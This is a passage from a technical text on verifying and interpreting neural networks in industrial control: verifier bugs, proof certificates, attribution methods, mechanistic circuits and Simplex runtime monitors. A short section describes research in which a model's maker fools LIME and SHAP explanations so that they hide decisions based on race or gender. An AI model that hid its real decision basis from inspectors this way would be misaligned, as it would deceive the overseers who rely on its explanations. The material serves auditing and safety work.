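An error of one millionth would make no difference in controlling a heater, but it can change a decision by moving a score from just below a threshold to just above it. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard showed in a 2020 paper on exploiting rounding errors in verified networks that an attacker can search for inputs where this happens.

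Rounding has also caused trouble in the competition. In earlier years, the organisers accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits by no more than a small tolerance. One verifier could then prove a property while another found a "counterexample" just outside the permitted inputs, and both could count as correct. Since 2026, the input has to satisfy the limits exactly. If the output misses the required value by no more than 0.0001, the verifier that found the counterexample keeps its points, but the organisers do not use it to penalise a verifier that reported a proof. Ladner and colleagues describe this as a compromise, since their reference program also rounds.

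Engineers can allow for rounding error by proving a stricter limit than they need, such as 1.19 instead of 1.2, if the error is certain to be smaller than the difference. Some verifiers also include rounding error in their bounds. PyRAT's developers say that it does so on ordinary processors, but do not say the same for graphics processors, which are faster.

A supplier that compresses a network to fit a small controller creates a bigger discrepancy. The compressed network has different weights, so it needs its own proof, which may be harder to get. VNN-COMP included three traffic-sign recognition networks that store most of their weights as +1 or −1 to save memory and energy. The best verifier found counterexamples for 36 of the 45 instances, and no verifier proved any of the other nine.

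### Repeating the proof after retraining

A proof applies to one exact set of weights, so it no longer holds once a plant retrains the network, even if the new version gets the same test scores. This matters less for a small network because the plant can easily repeat the proof. The time limits for all 62 Collins instances added up to six hours, so a plant that retrained a similar network every month could check each new version overnight.

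A retrained network may fail verification or be harder to verify than the old one. One VNN-COMP benchmark uses ReluSplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same outputs but its properties are harder to prove. The two leading verifiers solved all 120 instances, but PyRAT solved only 94. Retraining could have a similar effect by accident. The plant needs a rule for when the new network doesn't pass, such as keeping the old version in service until it does.

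Old proofs may be reusable if a verifier compares the old and new networks. Suppose the old network's output never exceeds 1.1, and the verifier proves that the two networks' outputs differ by at most 0.05 for any permitted input. The new output then never exceeds 1.15, which satisfies a limit of 1.2. The comparison may take longer than one direct proof, because the verifier has to analyse both networks, but a single comparison could carry over dozens of old results. It would help least where the plant has drifted most, because retraining is supposed to change the outputs there.

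Engineers had no standard way to put such questions to a verifier until the release of version 2.0 of VNN-LIB, the language in which they write properties for the competition. The first version lacked a precise definition, so each team wrote its own parser, and the parsers accepted slightly different files. The new version has a formal grammar and can also express nonlinear formulas. Every benchmark in the regular track was already available in it.

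The first results show why comparisons are useful. One new benchmark, apparently about monotonicity, used networks from the aircraft collision-avoidance system that researchers have studied since 2017. Four verifiers found a counterexample to every one of its 50 properties. Another benchmark, judging by its name and format, compares networks with the same design but different weights, such as a network before and after retraining. On that benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 46 of 50 properties and found counterexamples to the other four. VNN-LIB 2.0 makes it easier to state a requirement exactly, but it does not help engineers define a defect such as a scratch.

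### Faulty verifiers

A verifier is a complicated program and can have bugs of its own. The competition's report counts incorrect results and missing counterexamples together.

| Verifier | Incorrect results or missing counterexamples |
|---|---|
| Agate | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 94 |
| nnenum | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 14 |
| ACT | 10 |
| SobolBox | 2 |
| CORA | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 |

The other five verifiers, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none. The figures combine two different faults. When a verifier wrongly reports that a property is false, the error only wastes time, because an engineer can run the network on the supposed counterexample and see that nothing is wrong. But if it wrongly reports a proof, nothing warns the engineer, and the plant may put a dangerous network into service.

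Agate's total is therefore less alarming than it looks. Its developer traced the poor result to a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples, and has since fixed the bug. For NeuralSAT, 86 of the 94 cases came from a sentence-classification benchmark. The other eight came from SoundnessBench, which can expose false proofs because it contains counterexamples that ordinary searches are unlikely to find. The published totals do not show how many of the 94 were false proofs. The one penalty for α,β-CROWN also came from SoundnessBench, which the tool's own team had proposed.

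These figures may also be too low, because the organisers usually do not know the right answer and can identify a false proof only if another verifier finds a valid counterexample. SobolBox, for example, tests many inputs, searches around the most extreme outputs and reports that a property holds if it finds no violation. Its developer says these answers are not sound, but the competition counted 204 of them as proofs.

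A result for ACT, which came tenth overall, is also hard to interpret. It reported proofs for all 200 instances in a benchmark of image networks, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN. ACT may use a much better method for these networks, but it solved only 49 of 200 instances in another image benchmark and received penalties elsewhere. The proposers of the first benchmark had also removed most of the images with known adversarial examples, so a false proof would probably have gone unnoticed.

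Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, avoided this problem by building networks whose robustness they could prove by hand. One of their methods makes the first layer ignore all the permitted changes. If a reading of 5 may change by up to 0.1, the first layer computes

2 + ReLU(4.9 − x) + ReLU(x − 5.1),

which equals 2 for every x from 4.9 to 5.1. The layers after it always receive the same number, so the final output cannot change, however large the rest of the network is.

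Another method uses pairs of neurons that cannot both be off. For example, if two neurons have totals x + 0.1 and −x + 0.1, where x lies between −1 and 1, the totals add up to 0.2, so the larger is at least 0.1. Either neuron can be off, so a verifier that bounds each one separately incorrectly allows both to be off at once. It then has to split into cases to rule that out.

They ran five verifiers on 225 of these instances, with up to ten minutes for each. The table gives the number of correct answers.

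| Verifier | All 225 instances | 14 instances with paired neurons |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 193 | 13 |
| NeuralSAT | 188 | 6 |
| PyRAT | 160 | 14 |
| Marabou | 122 | 2 |
| nnenum | 105 | 0 |

Many of the failures were timeouts or came from network designs that a verifier could not read. But several verifiers wrongly reported that a robust network was not robust, mostly because of numerical tolerances, for example when the permitted change was 99.9% of the smallest change that would alter the label. The test computer had no graphics processor, which probably put α,β-CROWN at a disadvantage.

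A separate test on networks known not to be robust exposed a more serious fault: one popular verifier mishandled properties that contain "or" and reported false proofs. Robustness properties often take this form, because a network mislabels an input if it scores the second category, or the third, or any other above the correct one. The verifier's developers fixed the bug after Troxell and colleagues contacted them. A plant that had relied on this verifier would have to repeat its proofs with the corrected version, even if its networks had not changed.

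### Proofs that a second program can check

Running two unrelated verifiers reduces the risk, although both may share a library or a mistaken assumption. A more reliable solution is for the verifier to produce a proof certificate, a record of its proof that a much simpler program can check.

For the two-neuron heating network in the last section, a certificate that the output y never exceeds 1.2 could consist of three lines:

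- If the first neuron is off, y ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 ≤ 1.
- If both neurons are on, y = 2x₁ − 1 ≤ 1.
- If only the first neuron is on, y = x₁ − x₂ ≤ 1.

The checker confirms that these cases cover every possibility and that each inequality follows from the weights and the limits on the inputs. It does not depend on how the verifier chose the cases. A bug in the verifier might produce a wrong certificate, but the checker would reject it. The checker can also catch any rounding errors the verifier made by using exact fractions, which would be too slow for the whole search. An engineer still has to trust the checker, but it may be short enough to read or even to verify formally.

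A counterexample works like a certificate because anyone can check it by running the network on it. α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 instances in 2026, 1,182 of them by finding a counterexample. For the other 1,982, the competition accepted the verifier's result without requiring a certificate. Ladner and colleagues point to growing research on producing certificates and say that requiring them is a longer-term goal.

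One obstacle is size, because a proof that needs a million cases has a certificate with a million entries unless someone finds a shorter argument from how the network works internally. Certificates would also let a supplier run the computationally demanding search on its own computers, and the plant or a regulator could check the result without trusting the supplier's software. They would still need the network's weights for the check and would have to decide whether the proven property is the one that keeps the plant safe.

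## Interpretability methods and how far they can be trusted

A proof can show that a network always shuts a valve above a certain depth, but an operator who gets an unexpected alarm usually wants to know which reading caused it. Interpretability is the study of making a model's decisions or inner workings understandable to people. Its most widely used methods score how much each input contributed to a single output. Others examine a network's internal parts, or replace the network with a model that people can read.

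### Dividing an output among the inputs

An attribution is a score for how much each input contributed to one output of a model. SHAP, one of the best-known attribution methods, takes its formula from game theory, where Lloyd Shapley devised it to divide a team's winnings among the players. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define the score of input i as

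φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

Here n is the number of inputs, the sum runs over every set S of inputs other than i, and v(S) is the model's expected output when only the readings in S are known. The formula gives the average change in expected output when input i is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the readings one at a time.

In a weighted sum, each input's Shapley value is its weight times its difference from its average. Suppose the tank valve's score is depth + 0.5 × inflow, the average depth is 6 metres and the average inflow is 2 cubic metres a minute, so the average score is 7. At a depth of 8 and an inflow of 3, the score is 9.5. Depth accounts for 8 − 6 = 2 of the 2.5 rise, and inflow accounts for the other 0.5 × (3 − 2) = 0.5. This shortcut doesn't work for a network, so software has to consider every combination of inputs. Four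 inputs have 16 combinations, but 50 have about 10¹⁵, so in practice the software estimates the Shapley values. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) lists several ways to do this, such as sampling some of the combinations or fitting a weighted linear regression.

Lundberg and Lee showed that only Shapley's formula meets three requirements: the scores add up to the output, a missing input gets zero, and an input's score does not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes more. However, the theorem does not specify how to compute v(S), the model's output when only the inputs in S are known, and two reasonable methods can give different scores.

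### Two sensors that always agree

Suppose sensors A and B measure the same temperature and have always shown the same value. The model outputs A's reading and ignores B. Both readings are now 1 degree above average.

To calculate the expected output when only B is known, software has to fill in a value for A. It can draw from all past records regardless of B's value, which gives A's average. Or it can use only the records in which B had its present value, and in all of those A was also 1 degree above average. The table shows the expected output relative to its average.

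| Readings revealed | A missing reading comes from any record | A missing reading comes from matching records |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A only | 1 | 1 |
| B only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a model reads sensor A but not sensor B, and the two sensors always agree. Shapley values score each sensor by how much it adds to the prediction, averaged over both orders of adding them. If missing readings are filled in from any record, A adds 1 whether it comes before or after B, so A scores 1 and B scores 0. If they are filled in only from records that match the reading already added, whichever sensor comes first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 0.5. An engineer who asks what the model uses would therefore get two answers, and the second gives half the credit to B, which the model never reads.

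Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, use an example of this kind to argue for drawing values from any record. They reason that an attribution should show how the output would respond if someone changed one input and left the others alone. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue instead that the choice depends on whether the purpose is to be true to the model or to the data. They show that different choices suit credit scoring and biological research.

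The difference matters when engineers check a model for hidden flaws. In the tank's records, the pump current was always ten times the inflow, and four valve rules fitted the records equally well. The table gives the scores for inflow and current when the inflow is 3 (average 2) and the current is 30 (average 20), assuming that depth varies independently of both.

| Rule | Inflow and current, values from any record | Inflow and current, matching records |
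|---|---|---|
| depth + 0.5 × inflow | 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| depth + 0.05 × current | 0 and 0.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| depth + 0.25 × inflow + 0.025 × current | 0.25 and 0.25 | 0.25 and 0.25 |
| depth + 2 × inflow − 0.15 × current | 2 and −1.5 | 0.25 and 0.25 |

Using values from matching records cannot distinguish the four rules, because it runs the model only on combinations of readings that have occurred, and all four rules agree on those. An engineer using this method would miss the dangerous last rule, in which a higher current keeps the valve open. Using values from any record reveals the flaw, giving the current a score of −1.5. But it also runs the model on combinations that the plant has never produced, such as an inflow of 3 with a current of 10, where a network's output may be meaningless.

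Lundberg and Lee define SHAP using matching records but suggest drawing from any record as an easier approximation. A supplier who reports "SHAP values" without saying which records were used has therefore not told the plant what the values measure. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) proposes a ten-item checklist of such assumptions for anyone who publishes attributions.

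### Heat maps

For photographs, software often displays attributions as a heat map, which colours each part of the image by its score. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel gets brighter. It can miss an important input if the output has levelled off. Suppose an alarm score is

1 − ReLU(1 − x),

which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 2, the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason for the alarm.

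Integrated gradients, a common remedy, averages the gradient along a straight line from a reference input to the actual one, then multiplies by the difference between them. From a reference of 0 to x = 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so the score is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is correct. With a reference of 1, however, the score would be zero. According to Sarpong and Commey, many implementations set every input in the reference to zero, which for a photograph usually means a black image. A completely black scratch on bright metal would then score zero, because its pixels do not differ from the reference.

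Grad-CAM, a popular method for convolutional networks, works with a late layer instead of the pixels. That layer consists of many grids, each recording where in the photograph a certain pattern appears. The heat map for a label is

ReLU(w₁A₁ + w₂A₂ + …),

where A₁, A₂ and so on are the grids. Each weight is the average gradient of the label's score with respect to the values in that grid. The grids are usually much coarser than the photograph, so the software stretches the result to fit, and the edge of a highlighted area says little about the exact edge of a crack.

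Different methods often disagree about the same output. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that both ranked the inputs in the same order. They also cite a proof that no attribution method can satisfy a certain small set of reasonable requirements at once, so better software will not remove every disagreement.

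### Heat maps as a check on inspection

Dong and colleagues compared heat maps to look for the 19 defects that their commutator-inspection network had missed. For each part that the network passed, they made Grad-CAM maps for the labels "defective" and "good", and a third map with FullGrad, which combines gradients from all layers and gives nearly the same map for either label. If there is a real defect, the FullGrad and "defective" maps tend to highlight the same spot. They therefore flagged a part if the FullGrad map's overlap with the "defective" map exceeded its overlap with the "good" map by more than 0.2.

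The table includes a second network with a different design. "Enhanced" means that every photograph was first altered slightly to bring out possible defects. The number of flagged parts can be calculated from the other two columns.

| Network and check | Defects still missed | Good parts still passed | Parts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| First network, no check | 19 | 887 | 0 |
| First network, confidence threshold | 17 | 874 | 15 |
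| First network, heat maps | 9 | 823 | 74 |
| First network, heat maps, enhanced | 2 | 419 | 485 |
| Second network, no check | 14 | 881 | 0 |
| Second network, heat maps | 4 | 763 | 128 |
| Second network, heat maps, enhanced | 0 | 250 | 645 |

The heat maps caught ten defects in the first network's output and the confidence threshold caught two, but the heat maps also flagged five times as many parts. About one in seven flagged parts was defective with either check, so the heat maps were no more precise. Dong and colleagues tried only one confidence threshold, and a stricter one might have caught more defects by flagging more parts. A fair comparison would require both checks to flag the same number of parts.

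In the last row, all 14 defects were caught, but an inspector would have to examine 645 of the 895 parts that the network had passed, and 645 parts chosen at random would include about 10 of the defects. The plain heat-map check is more practical because, with the second network, it caught 10 of the 14 defects while flagging 128 parts, or about one in seven of those passed.

### Finding the attacked sensor

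Early tests on plant data were encouraging but small. *Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) describes one that correctly located eight of ten attacks on the SWaT water-treatment testbed, using only the sensors and actuators with the largest prediction errors. The test left out SWaT's other 22 attacks. Another study considered only two attacks.

Fung and colleagues ran a much larger test, with five anomaly detectors, eight attribution methods and 156 manipulations of sensors or actuators. The data came from the SWaT and WADI water testbeds and a simulation of the Tennessee Eastman chemical process. Ranking components by their prediction errors worked poorly. Attribution methods such as SHAP did better, but only on readings from the start of the attack.

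Operators cannot time an attribution for when it would be accurate, because they do not know when an attack started. The detectors usually raised an alarm either immediately or long after the start, and attributions made at those times were inaccurate. For example, suppose an intruder holds a tank's inlet valve open at 10:00 and the alarm sounds at 10:20. By then the level, the outflow and perhaps a downstream pressure are abnormal too. An attribution may correctly show that the detector reacted to the level, but a technician who relies on it may then inspect a working level sensor instead of the valve.

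The hardest manipulations to trace were small ones and those of components with only a few settings, such as a valve that is open or shut. Combining several attribution methods gave better results than any single one. Fung and colleagues also think attributions could be useful for work that doesn't have to be done in real time, such as investigating an attack afterward, when engineers can go back through the records and try different starting times.

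*Enhancing Network Security Management in Water Systems using FM-based Attack Attribution* (2025) compared methods for identifying the attacked component on SWaT. SHAP placed it among its top five in about 21% of cases, the best result of the methods compared. Picking five of SWaT's 51 components at random would succeed about 10% of the time. On average, the attacked component was about 29% of the way down SHAP's list. If checking 50 sensors takes 25 hours, a technician working down such a list would find the attacked one in a little over seven hours on average, compared with nearly 13 hours in random order.

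An interpretability method can also locate an attack correctly by coincidence. *ShaTS* (2025) tests a variant of SHAP that scores groups of related readings over time. In three of its SWaT attacks, ordinary SHAP always ranked stage 1 of the treatment process first, which was correct for two attacks but wrong for the third, on a valve in stage 5. ShaTS ranked the correct stage first in all three. For individual components, both methods ranked the attacked pump first, but ShaTS gave it 82% of the credit and ordinary SHAP only 12%. Neither method ranked either of the two attacked valves first.

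*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) aims to make the comparisons more realistic. For each sensor, the method finds normal periods in which all the other sensors behaved much as they do now. It then replaces that sensor's readings with those from the normal periods and measures how far the anomaly score falls. Suppose the inflow is 3 and someone has falsified the pump current to read 50. The method would replace the 50 with a value near 30, the normal current for that inflow, and the alarm should stop. Mishra and colleagues report that the method identifies root causes better than existing methods on SWaT and a second data set. They also applied it to records from a blast furnace.

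This use of matching records is suitable for finding a falsified sensor, although it worked badly for checking the valve rules. A falsified reading breaks the usual link between sensors, and replacing the reading restores it. When sensors A and B rise together as normal, replacing A's reading with one that matches B changes nothing, so A scores zero even if the model depends entirely on it. An engineer should therefore not use these scores to decide which sensors a model needs.

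All of these tests compare attributions with a list of the attacked components, but they do not measure whether operators make better decisions when they see the attributions. According to Fung and colleagues, a survey of operators suggests that attributions can help with diagnosis, but operators' opinions are weaker evidence than their measured performance. Lundberg and Lee found that SHAP agreed better with people's intuition than several other methods, which could be a disadvantage if the intuition is wrong. A proper trial would give the same simulated faults to operators with and without attributions, and would record how long they took and how often they replaced a working part. It should include some wrong attributions, since a wrong ranking that looks certain could delay an operator who would otherwise have checked the right valve early.

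### Explanations that a supplier has manipulated

Someone may also make an explanation wrong on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that the maker of a model can control what these two methods report about it. Using data on criminal defendants, crime in different communities and loan applicants, they built classifiers that decided entirely by race or gender, but the explanations attributed their decisions to harmless inputs.

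None of those data came from industry, but a supplier might have similar reasons to hide that a detector depends on a sensor the buyer considers unreliable. Attributions are therefore weak evidence in an acceptance test if the supplier could gain from misleading ones. A plant operator with access to the weights can ask for stronger evidence.

A formal explanation is a set of inputs together with a proof that keeping them at their present values keeps the output the same, whatever values the other inputs take within their allowed ranges. Because the proof covers every combination of values in those ranges, the verifier accounts for any way the model might behave differently during the check.

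Suppose a valve shuts when a score exceeds 9. The depth is 8.4 metres, the inflow is 3 (range 0 to 4) and the pump current is 30 (range 0 to 40). Under the rule depth + 0.5 × inflow, the score is 9.9, so the valve shuts. The depth and inflow together are sufficient to guarantee this, because the current has no effect. The depth alone is not sufficient, since an inflow of zero would lower the score to 8.4. Under the rule depth + 2 × inflow − 0.15 × current, the score is also 9.9, but a current of 40 would lower it to 8.4, so the explanation has to include the current. A verifier can make the same checks on a network too opaque for people to work them out by hand.

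To find a short explanation, software starts with all the inputs and tries to release them one at a time. Each time, a verifier has to prove that the output cannot change. The tank network needs four such proofs, but a photograph of 10,000 pixels needs 10,000, which would take nearly three hours at one second each. Even for small images, the verifier fails to finish some proofs within 1,000 seconds. When it runs out of time, the software can keep that input in the explanation, which remains correct but may be longer than necessary.

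Formal explanations have some of the same weaknesses as other proofs. The allowed ranges may include impossible combinations of readings, which can add unnecessary inputs to the explanation. The result can also depend on the order in which the software releases the inputs. For example, if a valve shuts whenever either of two gauges reads above 9, and both do, either gauge is sufficient, but the explanation will include only one.

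### Switching off parts of a network

Mechanistic interpretability aims to explain what a network's internal parts do, whereas attributions treat the network as a whole. A researcher might notice that one neuron in an inspection network responds strongly to photographs of cracks and label it a crack detector. The 2026 findings that most neurons in some networks have one main function make such labels more plausible, but the neuron's response alone does not show that the network uses that neuron to detect cracks.

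Researchers test a neuron's label by fixing the neuron's output at zero, or at its average, and running the network again. If the network still classifies cracked lighters as defective, either the neuron was unnecessary or other neurons can do the same job. Researchers can repeat this for every part of the network and keep only the parts that the output depends on, which are together called a circuit.

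A circuit that works for one input may fail for another very close to it. The two-neuron heating network from the chapter on proofs shows how:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ + h₂

At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so switching off the second neuron doesn't change the output. A researcher who tested only this input might conclude that the first neuron is the whole circuit. But if x₂ rises to 0.1, h₁ falls to 0.9 and h₂ rises to 0.1. The full network still outputs 1, while the supposed circuit outputs 0.9.

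Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, measured how often this happens. They searched for circuits in four image networks using two methods. The first accepted a circuit if it agreed with the full network on sample images, to within a set tolerance. The second used the verifier α,β-CROWN to prove that the circuit and the network agreed for every small change to those images. The verifier runs both on the same input and bounds the difference between their outputs.

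| Images | Sample-based circuits that held for all small changes | Time for each, using samples | Time for each, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| Aircraft taxiing camera (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

The circuits with a proof were all correct for nearby images, as the method guarantees. They were only slightly larger than the circuits found from samples, with an average of 6.8 filters compared with 5.8 for the taxiing network. A filter is a group of neurons that detect the same pattern in different parts of an image. So the sample-based method usually left out only a small part of the circuit, but enough to make its circuits wrong for nearby images.

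The result also depends on what replaces the missing parts. A value of zero may never occur in normal operation, and even an average may be unrealistic. When Hadad and colleagues let the missing parts of the taxiing network take any values they could have for nearby images, 57% of the circuits found with zeros still held, as did 63% of those found with averages.

Testing parts one at a time can also mislead. If one neuron adds 5 to the output and another subtracts 5, switching off either one changes the output, but switching off both does not. The usual test would mark both as essential, even though they can be removed together. Hadad and colleagues describe conditions under which testing one part at a time cannot leave behind such a removable group. They also describe a slower method that searches for the smallest possible circuit.

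The taxiing camera is the closest of these four to an industrial system, but its network was still small enough to verify. A factory could apply the same method to an inspection network of similar size. Three minutes per circuit would be fast enough for studying a handful of mistakes, but too slow for explaining the network's decision about every part on a production line.

Engineers can also use interventions to repair a model. In *DeepProv*, Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues (2025) recorded which neurons were active when networks processed normal and adversarial inputs. Where the patterns differed, they switched off or adjusted neurons without changing any weights. In tests on image classification and malware detection, doing this in a single layer improved accuracy under attack by about 55% on average. In some cases, switching off one neuron gave a 20% improvement. A plant would have to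 repeat its tests and proofs after such a repair, as it would after retraining. It should also run new attacks on the repaired network, because the repairs were based on known attacks and a new one might work differently.

### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Researchers can disagree about whether they understand a network, and a circuit diagram rarely settles the disagreement. Compact proofs offer a stricter test. Understanding how a model works should help someone prove something about it with less computation than running it on every input.

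In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used mechanistic interpretability to prove performance guarantees for 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had learned to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs, so all of them can be checked.

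The models turned out to use a simple method. Each gives every number in the list a weight, which is multiplied by about 3.4 when the number increases by 1. It then copies the numbers in proportion to their weights, so it usually outputs the largest. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

In a weighted mixture, if 50 wins in (50, 12, 12, 7), (50, 31, 31, 7) and a few other simple lists, it must also win in (50, 12, 31, 7). The proof therefore needs to cover only lists with at most three different numbers. Shorter proofs use more of the explanation, such as the fact that a number's weight depends almost entirely on its size. The table gives the approximate computation each proof requires and the accuracy it guarantees, averaged over the models.

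| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| A shorter proof using more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, without a technique for combining errors | 2 million | 34.9% |

Using the simpler lists cuts the work by a factor of about 4 million and lowers the guaranteed accuracy by less than five percentage points. The still shorter proofs lower it much more, because the explanation is not exactly true. The models contain small irregularities that nobody can explain, and a proof has to assume that these combine in the worst possible way. Some of the 102 methods that Gross and colleagues tried guaranteed an accuracy of only 0.0003%.

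Such errors grow quickly in deep networks. Suppose each layer can double any error from the previous layer and adds a new error of 0.001. After ten layers, the worst case is

0.001 × (1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512) = 1.023,

more than 1,000 times the error from a single layer. In a real network, most of these errors would probably cancel out, but a proof cannot rely on that without a reason. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason to give.

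Later work used the method to test explanations of how networks work. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, studied small networks that combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Two earlier papers had given conflicting explanations of such networks. Wu and colleagues found structure that both had missed, and turned their own explanation into a proof. It ran three times faster than checking every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the models. The earlier explanations alone produced no useful guarantee, which is good evidence that they were incomplete. The new explanation may also be incomplete for many of the other 55%.

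People had to write these proofs by hand for each task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how a crosscoder, a second network that describes all of a model's layers with one shared list of features, could in principle produce them automatically. The main experiments use a language model that writes simple stories. The method gives a meaningful bound for some individual layers, but the errors are still too large to guarantee anything about the whole model. Much of the error arises because several features affect the same neuron at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid this helped. In one layer, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63% of the crosscoder's performance, compared with 10% after ordinary training.

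These results are far from ready for use in a plant. The guarantees also cover only average accuracy, which is the wrong kind of guarantee for a safety function. A model with a guaranteed accuracy of 95.3% could still be wrong on nearly 800,000 of the 16.8 million lists, and the proof does not show which ones. For small plant networks, a general-purpose verifier can already prove stronger properties without anyone understanding the network. Compact proofs could be more useful for large networks, where such verifiers run out of time, if researchers can solve the problem of growing errors.

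### Replacing the network with a readable model

Lundberg and Lee remark that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged people to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable ones instead. Rudin argued that an explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, since one that always agreed with the model would be equivalent to it. People who rely on such an explanation cannot easily tell when it is wrong. Rudin also argued that simple models are often as accurate as black-box models when the inputs are meaningful quantities, as most sensor readings are.

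Distillation is one way to get a readable model. Engineers run the network on many sets of readings, record its outputs and train a small decision tree, formula or set of rules to reproduce them. If the network stays in control and the simpler model only explains it, the explanation may be false wherever the two disagree. Engineers can instead put the simpler model in control and judge it by how well it runs the plant, in which case its disagreements with the network no longer matter.

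Suppose the tank network has learned to shut the valve when depth + 0.5 × inflow exceeds 9. A decision tree compares one reading at a time with a fixed limit, so it can only approximate this sloping boundary with steps. With inflows from 0 to 4, a tree with four steps could be:

| Inflow (m³ a minute) | Shut the valve above |
|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 8.75 m |
| 1 to 2 | 8.25 m |
| 2 to 3 | 7.75 m |
| 3 to 4 | 7.25 m |

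The four-step tree's limit is never more than 0.25 metres from the network's. A tree with twenty steps would reduce the maximum difference to 0.05 metres but would be harder to read. Engineers could also lower every limit in the four-step tree by 0.25 metres so that it never shuts the valve later than the network would, though it might then shut it up to 0.5 metres early. The formula is exact and shorter than either tree, which is why symbolic formulas suit smooth relationships better.

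Proving properties of a small tree is easy because it has few cases. To show that the valve always shuts at depths from 9.1 to 12 metres, an engineer only has to check that all four limits in the table are below 9.1. The network might have had millions of regions to check. The tree also fits into an ordinary controller program, so the verifiers that engineers already use for ladder logic could check it along with the rest of the code. With a formula, an engineer can check some properties from the signs alone, such as the minus sign before the current in the worst valve rule.

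Distillation can copy a network's mistakes, and the data used for it limit what the readable model can learn. If the engineers use only recorded readings, the tree may depend on either the inflow or the current, as the network could. They can add simulated sensor failures, but the network's outputs for those may be wrong, so a process engineer should decide what the tree does in such cases.

The loss of accuracy depends on the task. For anomaly detection, the contamination tests by Ozbek and colleagues give a rough estimate, although they compared separately trained models, not distilled ones. Principal component analysis, which is much easier to inspect than a neural network, had an F1 score about 0.07 lower than the best neural detector with clean training data, but it held up far better with contaminated data. A plant that doubts the quality of its archive may therefore lose no accuracy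 by choosing the simpler model.

Engineers can also write rules to detect anomalies, for example that the tank's depth must rise when more water flows in than out. A broken rule raises the alarm and indicates what is wrong. Fung and colleagues point out that writing such rules takes process knowledge and effort, although researchers have developed ways to generate them automatically.

Engineers can also make a network easier to understand without replacing it. KASTEL's *Trustworthy Anomaly Detection for Industrial Control Systems* describes a detector that learns relationships only between components that are physically connected in the plant. It has fewer parameters than ordinary detectors, and KASTEL reports that it detects anomalies about as well as leading methods. It could not learn an accidental link between, for instance, a pump and an unconnected sensor in another building. It might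 still learn the wrong relationship between two connected components, so engineers would have to test it like any other network.

Visual inspection is harder to simplify because a single pixel means nothing to an inspector, so a tree that compared thousands of pixels with fixed limits would be as opaque as a network. If someone can describe a defect in advance, ordinary image-processing software can sometimes measure a mark's length, width and contrast, and a short rule can then reject any part with a scratch longer than 2 millimetres. If a network has to find and measure the mark, inspectors can read the rule but can't see how the network produced the measurement, and a part will pass if the network misses its scratch.

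## Verified safeguards around an unverified model

Engineers who can neither interpret nor verify a network can still limit what it does. They can let it run the equipment in ordinary conditions and add a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the network's inputs or outputs during operation and can override it. They then need to verify only the monitor and the fallback that takes over from the network, both of which can be short programs. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety, describes a failure-tolerant architecture as preferable to relying on better AI alone. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) reproduces the report's text unchanged.

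### A switch and a simple controller

The Simplex architecture has three parts. An advanced controller, such as a neural network, runs the plant well but comes with no guarantee. A simple controller performs worse, but engineers have verified that it keeps the plant safe. A verified switch determines which controller runs the plant. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), the architecture's original purpose was to test complex new controllers safely and to update controllers during operation.

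The switch has to hand control to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent an accident. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state recoverable if the simple controller, starting from that state, keeps the plant in recoverable states. A state can be safe without being recoverable, as when a car is still on the road but moving too fast for the next bend.

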